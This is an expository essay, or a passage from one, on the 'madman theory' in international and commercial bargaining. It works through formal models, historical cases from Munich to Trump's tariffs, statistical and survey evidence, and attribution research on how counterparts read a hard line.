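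Kydd and McManus (2017) formally model this problem in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*. In their model, the challenger can attack even after the target has met its demand. As McManus summarises the result, a lower cost of war can make it harder for the challenger to get its way peacefully, because the target hesitates to make concessions that would weaken its security. This difficulty arises even though the two sides can divide the disputed good at any point.

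Suppose the good is worth 100, and the challenger expects to win 50 in a war and lose 10 from the fighting. It will attack unless it gets at least 40. The target hands over 40, but this makes the challenger stronger. It now expects to win 70 in a war, so it will attack unless it gets 60. If the challenger expected to lose only 2 from fighting, the two figures would be 48 and 68. A challenger that minds war less can demand more each time, but the target can also see that the first concession won't be enough.

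In the model, a promise can help. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), explain that Kydd and McManus assume leaders face a political penalty at home if they break a public assurance. If that penalty is 15, the stronger challenger will settle for 45 instead of 60. Cebul and colleagues doubt that such penalties are large enough to rely on. The penalties may be especially small for dictators, and all four leaders in McManus's cases were dictators.

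### Why predictable extremism should work better than rage

The state in the example would lose 20 by yielding and 60 in a war, so its critical risk, in Ellsberg's sense, is one in three. If a leader seems to have extreme preferences about the district, the state may be almost certain that he will fight for it, and so yield. If he only seems hot-tempered, the state might put the chance of war at 25 per cent. Its expected loss from refusing is then 15, which is less than the 20 it would lose by yielding, so it refuses.

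A more vulnerable state, which would lose 100 in a war, would yield to either leader, since a 25 per cent chance of losing 100 is worse than losing 20. With these numbers, any state that would lose between 20 and 80 in a war yields to the leader with extreme preferences but defies the hot-tempered one. McManus expects some real opponents to fall in this range, so she rates situational departures as only "potentially helpful" in her table.

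If the leader might attack at any time, the target also has to consider the chance of war after yielding. Suppose the state would lose 60 in a war and 20 by yielding. One leader is 50 per cent likely to attack if the state refuses and certain not to if it yields. Refusing has an expected loss of 30, so the state yields. Another leader is 70 per cent likely to attack if the state refuses and 50 per cent likely to attack if it yields. Refusing now has an expected loss of 42, but yielding has an expected loss of 50, so the state refuses. The second leader is more dangerous whatever the state does, but he gets less. Yielding is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of attack by at least about 33 percentage points, and yielding to him reduces it by only 20.

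### Hitler and the Sudetenland

In 1938, Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, an ethnically German part of Czechoslovakia. The British Prime Minister, Neville Chamberlain, had called him a "mad dictator" two years earlier, and that August the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, told an American that Hitler was for all practical purposes a madman. Yet after meeting Hitler, Chamberlain told the cabinet that he had seen "no signs of insanity". The British ambassador, Nevile Henderson, was alarmed that Hitler's "sense of values is so abnormal that argument seems powerless". These officials thought Hitler was obsessed but did not expect him to act erratically. Chamberlain was certain that refusing him the Sudetenland would mean war.

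They also hoped that he wanted nothing else. Hitler assured Chamberlain that this was his last territorial ambition in Europe and that he did not want to rule people who weren't German. Chamberlain had already told his cabinet in March that seizing all of Czechoslovakia would not fit Hitler's policy. In late September, he told his closest colleagues he was satisfied that Hitler was telling the truth. That month, Britain and France agreed to let Hitler have the territory.

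By Fearon's reasoning, Hitler's assurance was no evidence that his aims were limited, since he would have said the same if he wanted the whole continent. McManus doubts that the British fully believed it, and thinks Chamberlain quite likely exaggerated his own trust to get the Munich Agreement approved. But if he needed to exaggerate, that suggests his colleagues cared whether Hitler's ambitions were limited.

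They could also have yielded without being convinced. In the example above, suppose the state is unsure whether it faces one demand or four. It loses 20 by yielding, plus another 60 if the leader turns out to want all four districts. Yielding is better than fighting now if the chance of four demands is below two thirds. Pauly (2025) writes in *The Art of Coercion* that every concession includes a bet that the target will avoid punishment. A leader who wants everything may therefore only need the state to think there is some chance that he doesn't.

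The British lost their bet within six months, when German troops occupied Prague and the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939. Most people there were not German, so Hitler could no longer plausibly claim that he only wanted to unite Germans. Two days later, Chamberlain asked in a speech in Birmingham whether this was a step towards dominating the world by force. By the end of the month, Britain had promised to help defend Poland, and it declared war when Germany invaded in September. Hitler's threats were at least as believable in 1939 as they had been in 1938, but his assurances were no longer credible. McManus's case study ends at Munich, but these later events fit her argument at least as well as the ones she describes.

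According to another explanation of Munich, in *Modeling threats and promises* (2023), Hitler abandoned his planned invasion at the last minute because he had come to believe that the British, French and Czechs would resist, and he preferred to avoid an all-out war. If so, Chamberlain was wrong to think him indifferent to the harm such a war would do. This is compatible with McManus's theory, which concerns only what opponents believe, but it means Hitler may have won the Sudetenland with a threat he would not have carried out in full.

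### Khrushchev and Berlin

In November 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end the Western powers' military access to West Berlin within six months. Western officials did not think he was obsessed with the city. The British ambassador in Moscow, Patrick Reilly, had called Khrushchev "a normal human being, with a normal family life", and pointed out that Khrushchev had lost a son in the Second World War. The director of the CIA, Allen Dulles, expected him to back down because the harm from a war would be too great.

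But Khrushchev shouted, drank heavily and took offence easily. In 1956, the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that Khrushchev was the first top Soviet leader capable of acting without calculating the consequences. During the Berlin crisis, Reilly feared that Western firmness might provoke a "wild emotional reaction". McManus classifies Khrushchev's apparent madness as situational because almost nobody suggested that he would start a war without provocation.

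The British government was willing to recognise East Germany and negotiate a new agreement on access to Berlin. President Eisenhower refused to give way because he thought doing so would gravely damage America's reputation and position in the world. In September 1959, Khrushchev abandoned the ultimatum. McManus concludes that a reputation for rage can sway a less resolute opponent but not one who will tolerate some risk of war.

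This case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Americans and the British also had different beliefs about Khrushchev. A State Department report in March 1959 argued that his mood swings were strategic, and Vice President Nixon came back from Moscow that summer convinced that Khrushchev was pretending. The Americans may have stood firm because they cared more about Berlin, as McManus argues, or because they were less frightened of Khrushchev.

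### Saddam Hussein and Qaddafi

After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had to let United Nations inspectors dismantle its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. It forced them out in 1998. British intelligence analysts described Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, as "a judicious political calculator", but also as a risk-taker driven to expand his power. They thought he wanted to be remembered alongside Nebuchadnezzar and Saladin, who both conquered Jerusalem. American analysts seem to have held similar views.

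President George W. Bush called Saddam a madman and doubted that anyone could keep him "in a box". Officials in his administration believed that Saddam must be seeking weapons of mass destruction, that threats would not stop him from using them, and that he would eventually come into conflict with the United States. Saddam let the inspectors back in in late 2002, but the United States invaded anyway the following year. McManus argues that Saddam could no longer offer any reassurance that Bush would believe.

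Bill Clinton's administration had reached a different conclusion about Saddam. Its intelligence analysts judged that his top priority was to keep his regime alive, and noted that threats had deterred him before. Clinton bombed Iraq but did not invade. This is the most informative comparison in McManus's article, because the leader stayed the same while his opponents' beliefs about him changed. But it cannot isolate the effect of those beliefs. McManus acknowledges that the attacks of September 11th 2001, which came between the two decisions, also mattered, as did the Bush administration's interventionist ideology. She also relies partly on memoirs by officials who had supported the war, and who had an obvious reason to remember Saddam as a man nobody could live in peace with.

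The Libyan leader Muammar al-Qaddafi had a worse reputation. He sponsored terrorism and claimed the Gulf of Sidra as Libyan waters. Officials in Ronald Reagan's administration thought that he had extreme goals, including a single Arab state, but that he often stopped pursuing any goal at all. Reagan called him "flaky", the CIA judged that he was "not controllable", and the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, repeated a rumour that an incurable venereal disease was causing him bouts of madness.

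In 1986, after a bombing at a Berlin disco, American aircraft struck targets in Libya that included the barracks where Qaddafi lived. Reagan said the raid would give Qaddafi "incentives and reasons to alter his criminal behavior", which makes little sense if Qaddafi did not respond to incentives. McManus suspects the real hope was to kill him. Reagan himself had chosen the barracks as a target, and the White House had drafted a statement calling Qaddafi's death "a fortunate by-product" of self-defence.

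Qaddafi survived, and his later career complicates the story because he could evidently bargain over consequences. Cebul and colleagues describe how, in 2003, he repeatedly asked for assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him, and dismantled his nuclear programme only after receiving them. In 2011, the United States joined the intervention that removed him from power. Other leaders may remember that when they consider giving up weapons in return for an American promise.

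### How much the cases prove

McManus presents her four cases as a check on whether the argument is plausible, not as proof. She had few cases to choose from, because few leaders have a clear reputation for madness and few crises have left good enough records. She also knew how each case had ended when she picked it. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that Khrushchev's and Nixon's nuclear threats both failed to convince their opponents, and a statistical study by McManus found that a reputation for madness rarely helps in a crisis.

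The most obvious rival explanation is military strength. Hitler and Khrushchev had formidable forces, while Saddam and Qaddafi were far weaker than the United States. In *The Credibility of Power*, Press (2004) found that German leaders in the 1930s judged British and French threats by the current military balance, not by whether the two countries had kept earlier commitments. If the British judged Hitler in the same way, his army may have mattered more than his obsession. In *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, Debs (2024) uses a formal model to argue that a strong state may go to war to crush a weak one and so avoid ever having to make concessions to it. This could explain an attack on Iraq or Libya even if nobody had thought their leaders mad.

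McManus replies that a stronger Saddam would still have given the United States a reason to attack before he grew even stronger. She adds that he and Gaddafi, though weak, would probably have got away with more if Washington had not seen each provocation as part of a pattern. Her first argument fits Iraq, where US officials feared future weapons, better than Libya, where Reagan's officials mainly justified the raid as protecting America's reputation.

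McManus also considers a difference in tactics. Hitler and Khrushchev made demands and threatened war if they were refused. Saddam and Qaddafi acted first, by expelling inspectors or sponsoring attacks, and then tried to deter a response. She cites Altman's argument that this approach should have helped them, since it left the United States to start the fighting. That is a fair answer to the claim that poor tactics explain their failure. But the worked examples and Kydd and McManus's model are about deciding whether to meet a demand, and the United States did not face that decision in either case. It largely tolerated the absence of inspectors for three years.

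McManus's theory also sets aside whether opponents know which type of leader they face, assuming that they have made up their minds and respond rationally. In her own cases, however, British officials disagreed about Hitler, the Americans changed their minds about Khrushchev, and two administrations saw Saddam differently. This uncertainty matters because an act that makes a threat credible may also make the leader look generally dangerous. A leader who goes to the brink of war over one province to look obsessed with it may instead convince others that he is a megalomaniac. Cebul and colleagues cite Abrahms (2013), who argues that people infer terrorists' aims from their methods, so extreme violence leads governments to expect extreme goals.

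### An experiment on assurances

An experiment can separate a leader's threats from his assurances, which historical cases can't do. In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues asked 1,028 Americans to imagine advising their government in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded sovereignty over some islands administered by Japan and threatened to put pressure on nearby American forces if the United States refused. Some respondents read that China had kept a territorial agreement with Vietnam for the previous five years, while others read that it had gone back to Vietnam to demand more. The researchers also varied whether China or the United States was stronger in the region.

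Respondents who read that China had kept its agreement found its assurances more credible, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and its threats no less credible. They were also about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand. When China was the stronger power, respondents believed its threats more, by about 0.4 points, and its assurances less, by about 0.2. On balance, they were readier to give in to a stronger China, but their lower trust in its assurances offset part of its advantage.

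These results support the mechanism behind McManus's argument, which is that people are more willing to concede when they expect the demands to stop. They also suggest that a negotiator can become more reassuring without becoming less threatening. However, the respondents were ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, and they were judging a country's record of restraint rather than a leader's apparent sanity. Nobody has yet run a similar experiment with all four of McManus's types.

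Pauly is less optimistic about combining threats with assurances. He describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more credible make the assurance less credible. He thinks this helps explain why American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on the count. But he thinks coercers can reduce the problem, for example by attaching separate punishments to separate demands, so that a target who gives way on one issue avoids at least some of the punishment.

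### Trade and ordinary bargaining

During Donald Trump's first presidency, McManus wrote that his volatility might help against Iran and North Korea, as long as he showed it had limits and cooperated with countries that made concessions. She also advised him to stop praising the Madman Theory in public, because pretending to be mad works only if others don't realise it is a pretence.

By 2025, Trump was applying similar tactics to trade. Talmadge and Seitz (2025), in *Why Trump's madman act doesn't work*, describe tariffs that the government paused and then reimposed, and argue that such tactics are unlikely to succeed. McManus's reasoning suggests that they could fail if a country expects new tariffs whether or not it makes a concession, because it would then gain very little by conceding.

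Her theory may not fully apply to trade disputes, because she built it for disputes that can end in war. A country that expects endless demands from a trading partner has no reason to attack it, and can look for other customers instead. It also has less to fear from a tariff than from an invasion, so a small chance of an irrational response is less likely to make it give in. But the target still has to compare giving in now with resisting now, and that comparison depends on how many more demands it expects.

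Suppose a manufacturer's only supplier of a component insists on a price rise that will cost the manufacturer $20,000. Changing suppliers would cost $60,000. If the supplier explains that its own copper costs have risen, and stays flexible about delivery dates and payment terms, the manufacturer will probably pay. If the supplier is stubborn about everything, the manufacturer may expect a similar increase every year. If it does, it will change suppliers now, even though the price rise is the same and the supplier's refusal to budge is just as believable.

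The supplier could reassure the manufacturer by signing a contract that fixes the new price for four years. Unlike Hitler's word, this promise would be credible because the manufacturer could enforce it. Businesses therefore have an advantage over states in reassuring the other side. McManus's view implies that general stubbornness should hurt negotiators less when they can make a binding commitment to limit their future demands.

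This view also implies that a stubborn character should not be a handicap in a truly one-time bargain. Someone who wants only a desk from a stranger needs to know whether she will refuse his price for it, not whether she is equally difficult about her chairs. Her general stubbornness should start to lose her sales when buyers expect to deal with her again, or when the sale leaves other things to settle, such as who pays if the desk arrives with a broken leg.

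## The view that a reputation for extremism costs more than it wins

Negotiators who gain by seeming obstinate in one dispute may lose those gains in the next one, or among their own supporters. A stranger selling one desk has no other bargain to protect, but people who doubt the value of looking immovable think most negotiators are closer to a government that owes money to several groups of creditors, each of which watches what the others get.

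### One reputation, two disputes

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser add a third player to Abreu and Gul's war of attrition, in which rational people hold out because they might pass for obstinate ones. In a version with our earlier numbers, Ann bargains with Ben over one dollar and with Carla over another. In each dispute, whoever gives in gets 40 cents and the other gets 60. All three see every concession and discount later money at 10 per cent a year. Any of them may be obstinate. Ann has what the paper calls a global type, which means she is obstinate in both disputes or in neither.

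Suppose Ann gives in to Carla. Ben then knows that Ann is rational, so she has no hope of outlasting him and immediately gives in to him too. Ann therefore can't yield to one of them and stay firm with the other.

This can leave Ann worse off only if Ben or Carla alone has the highest reputation for obstinacy at the start. Otherwise, all three can expect the same payoffs as in two separate disputes that the outsider can't observe.

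As before, Ann starts at 10 per cent and Ben at 2 per cent. Carla starts at 20 per cent. In separate disputes, Ben gives in to Ann immediately with probability 0.8, so she expects 56 cents from him. She is the weaker side against Carla and expects 40 cents, which brings her total to 96 cents.

In public disputes, Carla can wait at first. By holding out, Ann postpones two settlements of 40 cents each, which costs her 0.1 × 80 = 8 cents a year. Only Ben might give in to her while Carla waits, and she would gain 20 cents if he did. To keep her willing to wait, he has to give in at a rate of 8/20 = 0.4 a year, twice his rate in a separate dispute. As long as he doesn't give in, his reputation also grows twice as fast.

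This is bad for Ann because it makes Ben less likely to surrender on the first day. In a separate dispute, his reputation had to jump from 2 to 10 per cent at the start to match hers. Now the two reputations have to match only when they reach Carla's 20 per cent. Ann's reputation takes about three and a half years to double, and Ben's quadruples in that time, so his has to jump to only 5 per cent at the start. He therefore has to surrender at once with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8. Ann gets a dollar in total if he does and can expect 80 cents if he doesn't, so her average is 92 cents.

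She does worse still if her dispute with Carla is over four dollars. Waiting then costs her so much that Ben has to give in at a rate of 1 a year, and his reputation grows so fast that it would be fully established before hers. Ann therefore has to make the initial jump, by giving in to both of them at the start 21 per cent of the time.

| | Starting reputation | Separate disputes | Public disputes | Separate, Carla's over $4 | Public, Carla's over $4 |
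|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | $0.96 | $0.92 | $2.16 | $2.00 |
| Ben | 2% | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.44 |
| Carla | 20% | $0.50 | $0.48 | $2.00 | $1.89 |

Carla loses because Ann is less likely to surrender to her on the first day. Ben, the weakest of the three, gains when Ann has a bigger fight elsewhere. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest that this may be why small holdout creditors can extract very good terms from a government whose main negotiation is with somebody else. They offer this as an illustration and don't test it.

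Ann can never do better in public disputes than in separate ones. If she has the highest reputation, nothing changes. If she has the lowest, she expects only the share of somebody who gives in, whether or not the disputes are public. If she is in the middle, all she can expect beyond that share comes from the chance that Ben surrenders at once. In a separate dispute, this chance is

1 − b/a,

where *a* and *b* are Ann's and Ben's reputations. In public disputes it is

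1 − (b/a) × (c/a)^s,

where *c* is Carla's reputation and *s* is the size of her dispute relative to Ben's. Since *c* is larger than *a*, the second chance is always smaller. (When the second formula gives a negative number, Ben never surrenders at once and Ann sometimes does.)

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser say that this overturns the principle that toughness pays, but they compare public disputes with separate ones, not a tough Ann with a flexible one. If Ben and Carla were sure that Ann was rational, she would get 80 cents. With a dollar at stake in each dispute, her reputation is still worth 12 cents to her when the disputes are public, compared with 16 when they are separate. With four dollars at stake in Carla's dispute, it is worth nothing. So in these examples the theory shows that a reputation for obstinacy can become worthless, but not that it does harm.

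Ann would lose even if obstinate people were rare. Only the ratios between the three reputations matter, so if all three were a million times smaller, she would still lose 4 cents when both disputes are over a dollar. But the players in this model can't choose what to demand. In Kambe's model they can, and the advantage of being the player more likely to be obstinate fades as obstinacy becomes rare. If Ann could moderate her demands, her loss might fade in the same way.

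### Taking disputes in turn, or keeping the terms quiet

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser find that Ann can make things worse for herself by trying to settle with Carla before she starts on Ben. Even if all three start with the same reputation, Ann may have to surrender to Carla at the outset with some probability, and she does worse than she would in separate disputes. Holding out against Carla also delays whatever Ann could get from Ben, so she loses more by waiting. To keep Ann in the contest, Carla has to give in at a higher rate, which makes Carla's reputation grow faster than Ann's while both hold out. Ann's reputation can keep up only if she risks surrendering at the outset.

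Secrecy doesn't protect Ann either. If Ben learns that Ann and Carla have settled, but not which of them gave in, he still has some evidence that Ann is flexible, because obstinate people never give in. If the two were equally likely to have yielded, his estimate that Ann is obstinate falls by half, say from 10 to 5 per cent. If his own reputation for obstinacy is 10 per cent, Ann is now the weaker side and has to surrender to him at once half the time. Secrecy can hurt her in this way even if she started with the highest reputation of the three, in which case full publicity would not have hurt her. A negotiator who has won a concession therefore has a good reason to publicise who made it.

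The paper also reports a numerical example with a fourth player, in which the player at the centre again loses and the weakest of the others gains.

### Leaders with a reputation for madness

McManus's *Crazy like a Fox?* (2021) was the first large statistical study of how a reputation for madness affects leaders. McManus used news reports to classify each leader's reputation for madness as strong, slight or nonexistent. Leaders had a strong reputation in about 0.5 per cent of pairings and a slight one in 12 per cent. She used the previous year's reputation to predict each year's events, so that reports about a crisis wouldn't count as a cause of it.

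*Crazy Like a Fox?* first appeared online in 2019. In 2020, McManus found that she had miscoded the variable for relative military power, and correcting it changed her estimates. The figures here come from her correction.

McManus first asked whether seeming mad deters other states from starting disputes. Each of her 62,384 observations pairs a possible challenger with a possible target in one year. In about 0.7 per cent of them, the challenger started a militarised dispute, meaning it threatened, displayed or used force. For a pair with a 0.7 per cent risk, her estimates imply that the risk rises to 1.1 per cent if the target's leader has a slight reputation for madness, and to about 6 per cent if the reputation is strong. A strong reputation therefore seems to attract challenges. The estimate for strong reputations stayed large and statistically significant in more than twenty alternative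 versions of the analysis, including one that ignored quotations in the news reports and another that used only non-US sources.

She also asked whether a leader who has already started a dispute does better by seeming mad. She studied 759 disputes and counted the challenger as having failed if the target responded with military action, which happened in 42 per cent of them. In a dispute with that average risk, a strong reputation for madness raises the chance of a military response to about 59 per cent. A slight reputation has no clear effect on average.

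The second result is much shakier. Challengers whose leaders had a strong reputation for madness account for only about 2 per cent of the disputes, or roughly 15 cases. The effect falls by half and loses statistical significance when McManus ignores quotations, and it almost vanishes when she averages each leader's reputation over five years. Targets whose leaders had such a reputation were also less likely to answer with force, which isn't what one would expect of leaders who supposedly don't mind war.

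McManus did find one group of leaders who seem to benefit from a slight reputation for madness. It made military resistance less likely when the challenger held less than about 40 per cent of the two states' combined military capabilities. For a challenger with a fifth of those capabilities, her estimates imply that the chance of resistance falls from 42 to about 15 per cent in a dispute of average risk. A strong reputation for madness did more harm the more powerful the challenger was. Both findings fit the idea that a target won't yield to a leader it expects to attack anyway, since a weak and only mildly alarming leader is less of a danger after the target yields. In the deterrence data, though, a reputation for madness did more harm to leaders of weaker states.

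*Crazy Like a Fox?*, a talk abstract from the business school CEIBS, describes the same trade-off more directly, drawing on a survey and survey experiments. Seeming mad makes a leader's threats more credible but promises of peace less credible, especially if the leader has a very strong reputation for madness.

### Whether mad-seeming leaders get into harder disputes

These numbers could be misleading if leaders who seem mad also make more extreme demands. A leader who demands a neighbour's whole territory will meet more resistance than one who wants a fishing ground, and newspapers are more likely to call the first leader mad. The demand would then explain both the resistance and the reputation.

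Saddam Hussein may be skewing the deterrence estimates. He appears in twelve of the twenty observations that influence them most, and eight of those twelve are from 1991 or 1992, just after he invaded Kuwait. The invasion gave other states a reason to threaten him whatever they thought of his state of mind. No single observation has much weight, but a few leaders with strong reputations and many enemies could together affect the estimates considerably.

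To deal with this, McManus controlled for how many disputes each leader had recently started, and for military power, shared borders, distance and democracy. She also modeled the start of a dispute and the response to it together, to allow for unmeasured causes common to both. She found no sign of such causes, and the harmful effect of a strong reputation on crisis bargaining was larger in this model. In a smaller sample of 347 disputes, matched to be more alike, the estimate was also larger but only marginally significant. These steps don't completely rule out the problem, because the data don't record how much each side cared about what was in dispute.

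The way cases were selected could also hide the tactic's successes. If a frightened neighbour gives a mad-seeming leader what he wants, there is no militarised dispute and the case is not among the 759. But a neighbour that frightened should also be reluctant to start a dispute, and the larger data set shows more challenges to leaders who seem mad.

### Schwartz's reply

An experiment can avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides which respondents read about a mad leader. In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) found in five survey experiments that perceived madness gives a leader a limited advantage in coercive bargaining with foreign adversaries. He argues that this supports the Madman Theory more clearly than most earlier research did, and that others have underestimated the benefits of perceived madness abroad.

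This is a serious reply to McManus, whose estimates come from leaders who got their reputations by doing alarming things. If randomly describing a leader as mad improves their bargaining position, real "madmen" may have bargained poorly at least partly because of the other things they did.

Both sets of results may still be right. Survey respondents are judging a crisis already under way, where a frightening opponent is a reason to settle. McManus's deterrence estimates also cover rivals who aren't in a crisis yet and can decide whether to start one. A reputation for extremism could help a little during a crisis and hurt more before one. Survey respondents also lack a real government's intelligence reports, experience of the leader, and fear of what happens next.

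Schwartz doesn't recommend the tactic, because he also found that it does a leader significant political harm at home, which may make it less effective abroad. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* explains that voters value competence, so they tend to disapprove of a leader who seems unstable. Richard Nixon apparently understood this. He kept his own attempt at the tactic secret from the public, and in 1973 he said privately that America would never have a madman as president because the system throws such people out.

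Voters' disapproval weakens a leader's threat if foreigners expect it to end the policy early. Suppose a country would lose 20 by making a trade concession, and a threatened tariff would cost it 5 a month. If it expects the tariff to last a year, it gives in, since holding out would cost it 60. If it expects angry voters to force the leader to drop the tariff after three months, it would lose only 15, so it waits. Even if the leader is sincere, or seems mad, the country doubts that he can keep the tariff in place.

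Domestic opinion can strengthen a threat as well as weaken it. In Fearon's account of tying hands, a leader gains credibility because the public will punish him for backing down, whereas in Schwartz's account the public punishes him for seeming mad. A leader who wants to look committed therefore does better if voters share his position and would be angry to see him abandon it. If he frightens voters as well as foreigners, he loses credibility, and this is hard to avoid through secrecy because presidents now make their threats in public.

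### Two readings of Trump's record

Donald Trump has used the tactic more openly than Nixon did. According to Responsible Statecraft, in 2017 he reportedly instructed his trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, to tell South Korea that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute" rather than give it thirty days to make concessions on a trade agreement. In *Is Trump practising the madman theory?*, an April 2026 interview with Chakraborty, McManus said Trump had cultivated more of a madman image than most leaders. She thought he could seem both unpredictable and extreme, and that his closest counterpart was probably North Korea's Kim Jong Un.

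James Boys, a research fellow at University College London, gives a favourable account of Trump's use of the madman theory in the Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026). He credits the approach with the agreement that replaced NAFTA (the trade pact between the United States, Canada and Mexico), new trade terms with Japan and South Korea, and higher defence spending by NATO allies. He adds that Trump has often carried out threats that others had assumed were bluffs, such as imposing sweeping tariffs and bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. Responsible Statecraft, although critical, reports that the European Union, Vietnam and Israel offered to lower trade barriers in 2025, and that Britain made limited concessions.

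It is hard to say how many of these concessions came from seeming mad. Talmadge and Seitz attribute Trump's successes largely to the size of the American economy, which would give any president leverage over a country like Britain. The tactic may have received undue credit before. Washington credited John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, with ending the Korean War by hinting at nuclear attack, and Nixon called the method the "Dulles Ploy". The Bulwark's *‘Madman Theory’ Confronts a Real Madman* suggests that Stalin's death probably had more to do with the war's end.

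Both sides of the argument cite the replacement of NAFTA. Boys counts it as a success, but Talmadge and Seitz observe that after Canada agreed to renegotiate, Trump reopened the agreement he had negotiated himself. He also gave several reasons for his tariffs on Canada, including low defence spending, drug smuggling and unfair trade, so Canadian officials had trouble telling which concession would end the dispute. By the summer of 2026, Canada had stopped trying to identify one, and Zeitzoff (2026), in *It's a Mad World*, describes how its negotiators walked out over American demands ranging from the trucking industry to the status of the French language. Prime Minister Mark Carney then announced retaliatory tariffs, despite the likely cost to Canada's economy.

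The tactic won a first agreement from Canada, but a new demand followed, and Canada then resisted despite having strong economic reasons to give in. This looks much like the pattern McManus warned about. However, Trump had also talked of annexing Canada, and a government might refuse to bargain on those terms even with a sane neighbour.

The tactic has failed before because its demands were unclear. In October 1969, Nixon raised the alert level of some American nuclear forces, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into pushing North Vietnam to negotiate. Talmadge and Seitz report that the Soviets noticed the alert but couldn't tell what it was for, and may have thought it concerned their border conflict with China. Latham (2026) similarly criticizes current practice, arguing that volatility no longer works when it lacks clear objectives and visible limits.

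The record on China fits the argument about costs at home. After markets fell in April 2025 and American businesses protested, Trump paused many of his new tariffs for 90 days before he had reached any deal. In May, the United States temporarily cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 per cent without getting any specific, substantive concession. Responsible Statecraft argues that this showed foreign governments how much economic pain he would tolerate, and may have made him look saner than he wanted. Wall Street nicknamed the pattern "Trump Always Chickens Out", a reputation that does not help him bargain.

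A leader can repair that reputation by carrying out some threats, but must then bear the consequences. McManus told Chakraborty that Vladimir Putin's madman image faded somewhat because he never used nuclear weapons in Ukraine. In April 2026, Trump threatened to end "a whole civilisation" in Iran, then announced a two-week ceasefire while Iran remained defiant. Boys, who defends much of Trump's record, expects opponents to call his bluff more often as his approach becomes familiar and his term runs out. Worse, he adds, an opponent might attack first if it believes the threat.

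## How counterparts judge whether a hard line is a trait or a response

A negotiator's refusal to give way on one issue can hurt them on the next, depending on how observers explain it. McManus's view holds only if observers can tell an obsession with one province from a general desire for conquest. If people tend to see a stubborn character whatever the cause, even a hard line on a single issue will give the negotiator a harmful reputation, as the third view predicts.

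Psychologists call an explanation of someone's behaviour an attribution. *Semantic-based Unsupervised Framing Analysis (SUFA)* (2025) summarises three cues that Harold Kelley identified in 1973 and that people use to make attributions. Behaviour points to the situation if many others act in the same way (consensus) or if the person acts differently in other situations (distinctiveness). It points to the person's character if they act this way often (consistency).

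If a supplier insists on a price rise and every other supplier has raised its prices too, rising copper costs are a likelier explanation than stubbornness. Flexibility about delivery dates is a sign of distinctiveness, meaning that the hard line is specific to price. Consistency is of limited use here because a supplier who cares only about price and one who is stubborn about everything will both refuse to move on price every year. Repeated refusals show that the supplier wasn't just having a bad day, but only behaviour on other issues can distinguish these two suppliers.

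The same paper describes a theory by Jones and Davis (1965), in which people are more likely to infer character from behaviour that is freely chosen, socially unexpected or harmful. This could count against people who commit themselves on purpose. Schelling's house buyer chose to make his bet, so the seller may think he is a difficult man. She has less reason to think that about an agent whose board of directors set his budget.

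### What a concession on another issue is worth

The state threatened over a border district would lose 60 by fighting. It would lose 20 by yielding, or 80 if the leader then demanded three more districts. As before, yielding is better if the chance that he is a general hardliner, who would make all four demands, is below two thirds.

Suppose a state thinks the other country's leader is equally likely to be a general hardliner or a single-issue hardliner, and the two countries also have an unrelated dispute about fishing. A general hardliner is rigid about fishing with probability 0.9, and a single-issue hardliner with probability 0.2. With 100 leaders of each kind, 110 of the 200 would be rigid about fishing, and 90 of those would be general hardliners. Seeing rigidity therefore raises the chance that the leader is a general hardliner from 50 to 82 per cent. Seeing flexibility lowers it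 to 11 per cent, because only 10 of the 90 flexible leaders would be general hardliners.

Before the fishing talks, the state would have yielded the district, at an expected loss of 50. If the leader is then rigid about fishing, the state's expected loss from yielding rises to 69, so it fights. If he is flexible, that expected loss falls to 27. His threat over the district is equally believable in both cases.

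A leader who wants the district therefore has good reason to make visible concessions on fishing, because they make it believable that his extremism is limited to the district. A concession can outweigh an earlier refusal. If he is rigid about fishing but flexible about tariffs, a third dispute where the same probabilities apply, the chance that he is a general hardliner is 36 per cent.

General hardliners can anticipate this inference. If 60 per cent of them gave way on fishing to look harmless, flexibility there would lower the chance that the other side is a general hardliner only to 43 per cent. A concession is more convincing if a general hardliner would hate to make it, just as Fearon's signals of resolve have to be ones that a bluffer would be reluctant to send.

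### Mistaking a good outside offer for a bad character

People don't always weigh the evidence carefully when they judge why a counterpart takes a hard line. In *Misperceiving Negotiation Counterparts*, Morris, Larrick and Su (1999) studied salary negotiations in which they controlled the reason for one side's hard line. MBA students negotiated in pairs, one as a recruiter for a consulting firm and the other as a recruit. Each recruit could also expect an offer from another firm, and chance determined whether that offer was good or poor.

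In the second experiment, with 210 students, the good offer was worth about $95,000 and the poor one about $70,000. Recruits with the good offer wanted at least $98,000 on average, but recruiters would pay only about $96,000. These recruits had to haggle hard to get anything worth accepting, and only 54 per cent of their negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 98 per cent for recruits with the poor offer.

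Afterwards, the recruiters rated the recruits' personalities. To keep them from merely describing what had just happened, they were told to rate characteristics they would expect to see again in future. On a five-point scale of agreeableness, recruits with the good offer scored 3.16 and those with the poor offer 3.81. The offers were assigned at random, so there is no reason to think that the two groups differed in character. The first experiment, with 376 students and a good offer of only $85,000, produced a smaller gap in the same direction (3.38 against 3.65). In a pilot with 120 students, recruiters also rated recruits with good offers as more competitive, but the recruits' self-ratings did not depend on which offer they had.

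In the second experiment, the recruiters guessed that the recruit's other offer was worth about $96,000 when it was good and $84,000 when it was poor, so they had not overlooked it. But they still attributed the haggling mainly to character. Recruiters who reported more haggling saw the recruit as less agreeable (a standardised coefficient of 0.55, where 0 would mean no relationship). Haggling had a much weaker relationship with their estimate of the other offer (0.23, which was not quite statistically significant).

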